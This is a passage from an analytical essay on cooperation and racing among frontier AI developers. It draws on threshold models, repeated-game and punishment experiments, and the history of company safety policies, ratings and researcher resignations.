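*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains how imitation adds up across a group. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to restraint.

Suppose each of six developers will hold back once it sees a certain number of others doing so, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with a threshold of 0 holds back first. That is enough for the developer with a threshold of 1, and the two of them are enough for the next, until all six hold back. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first developer would still hold back, but nobody would join it, because every other developer would need to see at least two. Five of the six would race, although the average threshold would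 have risen only from 2.5 to about 2.7.

Five of the six companies in the second group are exactly as willing to hold back as before, but an observer might conclude from the group's behavior that AI companies care little about safety. A survey that found the average company fairly willing would be no better a guide, because the outcome depends on whether a developer is ready to move at each step.

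The thresholds correspond to the games in Grace's table. A developer that would hold back whatever its rivals did has a threshold of 0. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma has no threshold, because it will build however many others hold back. If a developer with no threshold replaced the one with a threshold of 5, the other five would still hold back. If it replaced the one with a threshold of 1, only the developer with a threshold of 0 would.

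### How large a committed minority has to be

A few people who refuse to follow the majority can sometimes get everyone else to switch. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many people this takes. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both people proposed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their partners' choices, yet each group soon settled on a single name.

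The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. They made up 15% to 35% of a group, depending on the trial. The old name survived when confederates were less than about a quarter of the group, but when they were a quarter or more, 72% to 100% of the group adopted the new one. In one case, adding a single confederate was enough to change the outcome. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, the tipping point depends on how many past encounters people take into account, so it isn't always a quarter.

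The experiment doesn't show that two determined companies out of six could convert the industry, even though two is more than a quarter of six. Its participants only wanted to match their partners, and earned the same whichever name they used. An AI company in a prisoner's dilemma would want to race ahead however many of its rivals were committed to holding back. The confederates also never ran short of money or lost staff to the majority, as a company that held back for a year might.

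News of a change can spread faster among AI companies than it did in the experiment, where participants met one pair at a time. AI companies all watch the same few rivals and can react within days. The experiment applies best where companies mainly want to match one another, for example on which tests to run or what to publish about them. The result also doesn't favor caution, because the confederates' name was no better than the one it replaced. A determined minority that wanted to skip a safety test could overturn the habit of running it.

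### The spread of written safety policies

The best-documented copying among AI companies is of written policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI, it also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company aimed to offer an example that others might draw on for their own policies.

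OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy of this kind, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By February 2026, GovAI counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic.

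OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains direct evidence of copying, though similar problems could also have led the companies to similar policies. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced Capability Reports, on what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports, on whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI adopted both six months later and noted the parallel with Anthropic's policy in a footnote. Another footnote credited Meta's framework with helping to inform OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

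The companies copied some of the substance. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now require stronger safeguards once a model could help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, and a model that crossed one company's threshold would probably cross the other's. Their thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, however, are similar mostly in form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, or at models that could replace all the company's research staff at up to five times the cost. OpenAI's highest threshold requires a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling of the rate of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

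OpenAI and Anthropic also promised different things. If a model crosses OpenAI's highest threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic lists ambitious safeguards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. OpenAI also has a category for cyberattacks, and its *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the highest level in that category. Anthropic's list of capability thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks.

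Both policies are still changing. At the start of December, Anthropic listed version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, as its current policy. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the highest level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced a rewrite on 18 August. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework to assess Astra. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working out how to codify the safety arguments it thought should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run.

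A company can quickly copy the idea of a policy while choosing its own thresholds and deciding later what it must do when it reaches them. The Seoul commitments allowed this by letting each signatory set its own limits. The four biggest labs had to commit to even less when they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026.

### Clauses that spread a lapse

The same policies contain clauses through which one company's haste can spread to the others. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic considered loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By October 2024, Anthropic had added in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because its own addition to the risk would then be small.

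OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

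The conditions would prevent a company from abandoning its safeguards all at once, but not necessarily from weakening them gradually. OpenAI must stay stricter than the lax developer, but the clause doesn't specify by how much. If the lax developer weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own further. If several companies had the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

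The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's release creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each of five other developers would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could plausibly call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk to 15%.

In the February 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind also recommended certain measures for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic went further a year later, dropping its pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive explained the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

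In its policy, Anthropic now explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore weakened its commitment because it expected rivals to lapse, before there was any lapse to copy.

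An appendix describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors once it has a model that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay as needed to match their standards. It has not committed to delay if even one close competitor is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases beyond these two.

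In the six-developer example, Anthropic's 2023 pledge amounted to a threshold of roughly 0. Its present commitment has a threshold of 5 when rivals are close behind. If the developer with a threshold of 0 changes it to 5, no developer holds back first and all six race. All six would still hold back if they started doing so at the same time, since each would see the other five holding back.

Restraint that depends on others can also unravel, and a lapse does the most damage when it comes from the developer that others were relying on to be careful. Suppose all six developers are holding back, with their original thresholds of 0 to 5, and the one with a threshold of 0 resumes for reasons of its own. The developer with a threshold of 5 now sees only four others holding back, so it resumes. The developer with a threshold of 4 then sees only three, and the process continues until all six are racing.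 If the developer with a threshold of 5 had lapsed first instead, the other five would have kept holding back.

There is still a good argument for conditional commitments, which suit an assurance game. They give a rival that knows about them a reason to hold back too, whereas unconditional restraint gives it no such reason and may let it take the lead. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended Anthropic's new policy and pointed out that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the commitments Anthropic abandoned included one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

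OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments differ in what they require when the company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has lapsed, so it must stay cautious when in doubt. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is far ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. It expects that it often won't have enough information to tell, and in those cases it is free to go ahead. This uncertainty matters less for Anthropic's existing protections against weapons misuse, which it promises to maintain or improve whatever others do.

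In the same appendix, Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and can adopt it at a similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks the same competition that spreads haste can also spread caution. When one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, market-like forces push its rivals to adopt it. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

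Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He wrote in November 2026 that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them.

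The mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company and most of them could work for its competitors. But Amodei gave no figures, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves the others. Also, recruits can reward a company only for what they notice and care about. A rival can publish a safety policy without falling far behind, but delaying its next model might drive away researchers who want to work at the frontier. Competition for recruits may therefore lead companies to copy each other's tests and documents more readily than a slower pace.

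Critics also argue that a company that has to stay near the front to be copied will speed up the whole field. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed ways Anthropic was doing this. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, but pointed to costly choices it had made in favor of caution, such as strict biological safeguards and a delay to the Mythos model. He stood by the strategy, and said the forces behind the race to the top were "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier.

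The following month, Amodei acknowledged the tension, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this, but that its record vindicated the approach. He added in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still raise others' standards, though less powerfully.

In Grace's model of safety and speed, safety work beats racing only if a large enough share of it benefits the rival. Grace treated that share as fixed, whereas Amodei is in effect claiming that it rises as a company gets closer to the front. If it rises steeply, a safety-minded company has a case for racing to stay at the front. But if rivals copy a company slightly behind almost as much as they copy the leader, racing does little to spread a company's safety work.

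The history of safety policies suggests that a developer doesn't have to lead the field for others to copy its written rules. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI had the stronger model, GPT-4, but it adopted a similar policy three months later. Meta was not leading the field when OpenAI borrowed from its framework in 2025. Both Anthropic and Meta were, however, large enough and close enough to the frontier to be taken seriously.

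## Can reputation hold a company to its word?

A company gives up little by copying a rival's safety policy until the policy requires it to stop or slow down. If no authority can enforce the policy, the company will follow it at that point only if breaking its word would hurt it more later than it helps now. Rivals can hurt the company by racing in response. Outsiders can too, if they know what it promised and treat it worse for breaking the promise.

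### Why a rival might keep a bargain

Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to hold back if they face the choice only once. If they face it every quarter, each can reward or punish what the other did before. Each quarter, a developer gets T (for temptation) if it races while the other holds back, R if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. In this example, they are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

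Suppose each developer holds back until it catches the other racing, and from then on races forever. Each values a payoff next quarter at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Holding back forever is then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T in the first quarter and P in every later one, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

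δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer does better by keeping the bargain if it values next quarter at least half as much as this one, even though it would gain by cheating today.

People in laboratory experiments partly follow this rule. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed chance of another round after each one, which corresponds to δ. T, R and P were 100, 65 and 35 points in the first version, which puts the threshold at 0.54, and 100, 75 and 45 in the second, which puts it at 0.45. At a one-half chance of another round, cooperation could therefore last only in the second version. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes in that version and in fewer than 3% in the first.

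Even 19% is not much. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 participants, and found that most people don't cooperate merely because the payoffs allow it. Cooperation becomes common only when it is still worthwhile for a player who is unsure whether the other will cooperate. The condition above leaves out S because a developer that trusts its rival never expects to be left behind, but S matters to a developer that is unsure. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to follow the same strategy or to race regardless. It will hold back only if δ is above 0.6 when S is 0, or above 0.8 when S is −5.

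People also respond more strongly to the prospect of future rounds once they have had practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated, for one set of payoffs, how first-round cooperation changes when the chance of another round rises from about 10% to about 90%. It goes from 49% to 62% among people playing their first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% among those playing their fifteenth. AI developers would be playing their first game, so they would lack this practice, and they might not get a second game.

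### Hidden cheating and the last round

So far the rival has responded to cheating after one quarter. If the rival takes *k* quarters to find out, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5. When δ is 0.9, the bargain holds with a delay of six quarters (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48). At that δ, a developer that could train models in secret for two years, or eight quarters, would do better by cheating.

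A breakthrough may also decide the race for good, after which nobody can reward or punish anyone for past conduct. If the chance of this each quarter is *h*, the weight a developer gives the next quarter falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − *h*). If rivals respond after one quarter, restraint fails once *h* exceeds about 44%. Few developers would put it that high, since a 44% chance every quarter amounts to a 90% chance within a year. But if cheating stays hidden for two quarters, the limit falls to 21%. For three quarters it is 12%, and for six it is 1%.

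These figures assume that cheating brings the same payoff as before. If the developer that cheats is also the most likely to make the breakthrough, T is larger. Raising T from 5 to 9 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and restraint then fails once *h* exceeds 17%, even if rivals respond after one quarter. A developer may therefore break a bargain it would have kept for years in an ordinary market if it expects AI to take over AI research soon and expects the first company to reach that point to stay ahead.

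Cooperation is even harder to sustain if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can be punished after that round, so everyone races in it. Since everyone will race in the last round anyway, nobody loses anything by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Dal Bó's experiment, people cooperated 38% of the time when there was a three-in-four chance of another round and 9% of the time in games played once. When the number of rounds was fixed in advance, cooperation in the final round was about as low as in the single-round games.

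People seldom reason all the way back to the beginning, however. In the earlier ten-round experiments that Dal Bó reviewed, they cooperated a good deal at first and less towards the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, also found that early cooperation depends on the details of the game, whereas reasoning back from the last round predicts none. Nobody can predict when the decisive breakthrough in AI will come, and this uncertainty probably helps developers cooperate. If they all came to believe that next year's training runs would settle the race, each would have a reason to break its word this year. The climate experiments involved a different uncertainty, about where the danger begins, which made cooperation collapse.

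Racing forever is also a clumsy punishment, because a breach may be a mistake. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is milder. But *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes how one accidental breach can set off a long series of retaliations between players who use it. More forgiving strategies do better. AI developers would often disagree about whether there had been a breach, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. And if racing is dangerous, a developer that punishes its rival by racing endangers itself, so the rival may doubt that it would. Customers, by contrast, can punish a careless company by leaving it, which doesn't add to the danger.

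### Reputation as a substitute for retaliation

Nowak calls the wider mechanism indirect reciprocity. Someone who helps a stranger may never meet that stranger again, but other people hear about it and become more willing to help the helper. He compares this to the invention of money. Two people who barter must each have what the other wants. Money removes that requirement, and a good reputation similarly lets someone get help from people they have never helped.

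His condition for it to work assumes that helping costs *c* and gives the other person *b*, and that people help everyone except those they know to be selfish. A helper among helpers gets *b* − *c*. A selfish person among helpers avoids the cost but receives help only from partners who don't know their record, so they get *b*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that a partner knows it. Helping is the better strategy when *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

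For a developer, *c* is what it gives up by holding back, and *b* is what it gains from the recruits, customers and officials who approve. If a delay costs $1 billion in sales and a reputation for caution is worth $4 billion, holding back pays as long as there is more than a 25% chance that those people know what the developer did. If the reputation is worth less than $1 billion, holding back doesn't pay even if they all know. A reputation may therefore be valuable enough to justify a month of extra testing but not nearly enough to justify a year's pause, which costs more.

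Outsiders also have to consider why a company stopped holding back. If they think less of any company that stops, one that resumes training because its rival broke their bargain loses as much respect as the rival. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes a similar problem in models where people consider only whether someone helped, and ignore whom they refused to help. Cooperation in those models is not stable once people make mistakes. The researchers Ohtsuki and Iwasa later found eight rules for judging reputations that can sustain cooperation.

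### What companies did after promising

Outsiders have had several chances to check AI companies' promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no items, each an excerpt from the original text. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

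The average company satisfied 53% of the items. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, satisfied 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This may mean that companies keep their word better when they have more reputation at stake. But companies that signed early also scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments had suited those companies' business practices better.

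Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives an average of 17% if Palantir gets no marks and 23% if it gets full marks, and at least ten companies scored zero. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a company that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score zero. It might stay silent for good reason, since describing security measures can weaken them. Other scores are probably too high. Watermarking averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. It is also unclear what the companies would have done without the commitments. And none of the eight commitments required a company to delay or give up a model, so even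 a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to slow down.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to hold back models that were too risky. They also agreed to give details of their risk limits before a summit in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. When the summit came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met their commitments.

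Meta and xAI were late but have since published full policies. Near the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, still showed six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still published none by the summer of 2026. Publishing a policy is the easiest part of the Seoul promise. It is harder to stop when the risks are too high, and no signatory has publicly faced that decision and stopped.

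### Do bad grades cost anything?

Regular ratings could make a company's record easier to know, and so raise *q*. The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which covered areas such as testing, safety policies, treatment of whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

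| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades in the later one and only Meta received a higher grade. If bad grades led companies to improve, more grades would probably have risen. The comparison is not exact, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the later edition, which may have lowered some grades.

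Some companies reject the standard. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The article also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. A company's supporters may therefore dismiss an F that its critics take seriously, which would limit the damage to its reputation.

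The institute's Max Tegmark told Axios that the index's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, and that more than half of them had answered it, when at first almost none were interested. Five of the nine did answer, but filling in a survey takes little effort, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in the index's success. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published fuller safety policies before the July edition, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, so the law may have been the main reason.

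In the clearest case, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February but still had a C+ and first place in July, as it had in the winter. The graders objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges, and the institute advised Anthropic to restore its own. But a broken pledge is only one of many items in the grade, and a company can stay first as long as its rivals look worse. xAI's F also didn't keep it out of the White House's voluntary accord in September. There is little public sign that any developer has lost customers, staff or contracts because of a low rating.

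Grades may still work slowly, or through other people, but only if someone acts on them. Wang and colleagues cite as a precedent an index of technology companies' respect for users' rights, which campaigners found useful because it gave them simple, newsworthy facts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which companies often responded to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affected hiring or their relations with regulators.

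People choosing an AI product may look at a different kind of rating. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that uses common tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The index is useful to buyers, but a company's model could rank first even if the company had just broken a promise to slow down.

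### Promises too vague to break

A sceptic can object that reputation does little to hold companies to their word, because they make promises too vague for anyone to show they broke them. The White House commitments included "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", and Wang and colleagues had to decide what counted as keeping them. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

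Safety policies have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. A policy that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could have done better by adopting what competitors already did, even if low scores are natural in a young field.

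A precise promise is of limited use if the company can rewrite it before it has to act. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revisions may be sensible responses to new evidence. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies sometimes weakened their policies without clear justification, and that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting its policy or backing away from a commitment.

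Worse, the public might give an AI company credit as soon as it makes a promise. The company would then have the benefit before doing the work, and would gain little more by following through. In Nowak's model, by contrast, people earn a good name by helping, not by announcing that they intend to. In The Midas Project's announcement, Jimmy Pham warned that companies might profit from the reputation their safety promises bring without keeping them.

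A public promise, even a loose one, gives other people something to cite. Graders were able to fault four companies for retreating from pause pledges because those pledges were in writing. Engineers who think a release breaks company policy can quote the policy to their managers, and a journalist can print the old version beside the new one. Courts may also be able to use a written promise, since California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety policy. It is unclear, though, what would count as a violation.

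This reply is convincing for promises with a date, a number or a named document. The Midas Project and METR could tell who had missed the Seoul deadline by checking whether each company had published a policy. The reply is much less convincing for a promise to manage risks "as appropriate", because employees and executives can disagree about whether the company has kept it. Penalties can also weaken the promises themselves, since a company that faces fines and bad headlines for breaking its own policy has a reason to write a looser one or none at all. Graders can offset this by marking companies down for vagueness or silence, as the Future of Life Institute does.

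Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggested that each company report its progress, for example six months after signing. They praised Anthropic for a web page that already lists its commitments beside what it has done about them. A promise not to start a training run above a stated size before a stated date would be specific enough, since any reader could tell what would break it. But outsiders would still need a way to find out how large the company's training runs were.

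## Who can make a developer pay for racing ahead?

When outsiders learn that a company has secretly broken a promise to limit its training runs, the company suffers for it only if somebody acts on the news, and whoever acts usually has to give something up. A cloud provider that cancels a reckless developer's contract loses the income, while everybody who might have been harmed shares the benefit. If the contract earns the provider $1 billion a year, and cancelling it would spare the world $50 billion in expected harm, the provider still loses by cancelling unless it would have borne more than 2% of that harm itself. Another provider may also take the contract, and then the first has lost the income without preventing the harm.

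Each party that could punish a developer would therefore rather leave the job to someone else, so distributed enforcement has the same free-rider problem it is supposed to solve among developers.

### Punishing those who don't punish

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a computer to simulate 20 players who could each cheat. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. Anyone who saw the cheating could give up 2 points to make the cheat lose 9. Players differed in how readily they cheated and punished, and successful players left more descendants. At first the punishers made cheating unprofitable. But they gave up points for a benefit that everyone shared, so they did worse than players who let cheats go. As punishers became rare, cheating tended to return.

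Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. Anyone who saw a player ignore cheating could give up 2 points to make that player lose 9. Giving up 2 points to punish a cheater is worthwhile if failing to punish carries a more than 22% chance of losing 9. In all five runs, the players came to punish readily and cheat little, though Axelrod noted that this required enough willing punishers at the start.

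Someone still has to punish the bystanders, and doing so also leaves the punisher worse off. Axelrod dealt with this by assuming that each player is as quick to punish bystanders as to punish cheats. The result is also fragile. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation and could get the opposite outcome by running it for longer or changing small details.

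Governments apply a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who don't punish violators, when they penalise foreign banks for dealing with a country under sanctions. In AI, engineers might refuse to work for a cloud provider that kept serving a reckless developer, though nothing that organised exists yet.

### Three experiments on fines

People are more willing to punish than Axelrod's first simulation would suggest. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter had 240 students play in groups of four. Each student got 20 money units a round and could invest any number of them in a shared project. Each unit invested returned 1.6 units to the group, split equally, so the investor got only 0.4 back. In half the rounds, students could then see what the others had invested and pay to fine them. Each unit spent on a fine took three from its target. No two students met more than once,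 so nobody could profit from a target's later good behavior.

Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once. In about three-quarters of cases, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less. Contributions rose over the rounds with fines and fell over the rounds without them.

Part of the reason is that imposing a fine cost less than the fine took away. Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) varied the amount taken for each unit spent from one to four, and people contributed more when fines took more. But an engineer who resigns from an AI company in protest may give up a far larger share of what they have than the company loses.

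*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements with and without penalties. Groups of eight people shared a resource that paid less per token as the group put in more, so each person was tempted to overuse it. Depending on the version of the experiment, they could talk once, fine each other for a fee, or both. The table shows what share of the greatest possible gain the groups obtained.

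| Version | Share of possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | – |
| Fines, no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, no fines | 55% | – |
| One discussion, fines set up by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, fines the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

When people could fine each other without first making an agreement, they spent so much on punishment that they ended up worse off than with no fines. Even without any penalties, a single conversation more than doubled the gain. But people often broke agreements that had no penalties. In groups that chose not to adopt fines, 42% of decisions broke the agreement, compared with 4% in groups that adopted them. Only a handful of groups played each version, so the exact percentages matter less than their order. The results suggest that AI developers' critics would achieve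 more if they and the developers first agreed on what counts as a breach.

The third experiment is less encouraging. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a game like Fehr and Gächter's with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, but kept each group together for the ten rounds in which fines were allowed. In some cities, people fined generous members as well as stingy ones, sometimes apparently in revenge for earlier fines. When fines were allowed, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. People punished generosity more in places where trust in the law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. The power to punish therefore helps cooperation only if people use it mostly against those who don't cooperate.

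### Ostrom's rules for sharing a resource

Elinor Ostrom, one of the researchers behind the second experiment, had also studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people managed for generations. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) gives eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. Five of them are relevant when the group is a few large firms.

Three principles for managing a shared resource could apply to AI developers. First, everyone should know who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie. Frontier developers are few enough to list, but deciding which training runs a limit would cover is harder. Second, monitors should be users themselves or accountable to the users. Rival developers have the skill to check on each other, but also a motive to exaggerate what they find. Third, penalties should start small and grow with repeated or serious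 breaches, so that one lapse doesn't end the arrangement. Starting small would avoid the endless retaliation that can follow a mistake, but it assumes that the first breach isn't a catastrophe.

Users also need a way to settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and a lawsuit that lasts years doesn't provide one. Finally, governments have to let users make their own rules, but antitrust law may stop competing AI companies from doing so.

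The fishers Ostrom studied lived off their fishery, so they went hungry if they overfished. By contrast, much of the harm from reckless AI would fall on people outside the companies developing it. Those people therefore have more reason than rival developers to punish a company that races ahead.

### What employees can do

Researchers have the most direct leverage over a developer, because it cannot build better models without them and few people can do the work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for the best researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers can refuse to work, and they can also speak out.

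Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years on the research that produces base models, but had moved from OpenAI only in July. Anthropic therefore lost someone it had employed for about two months. His former colleagues' response probably embarrassed the company more. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

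Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described several departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week that February. This time was different because, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, senior people who still worked at the company endorsed the warning. This works somewhat like a metanorm, since colleagues who stay silent after such a statement have to explain their silence.

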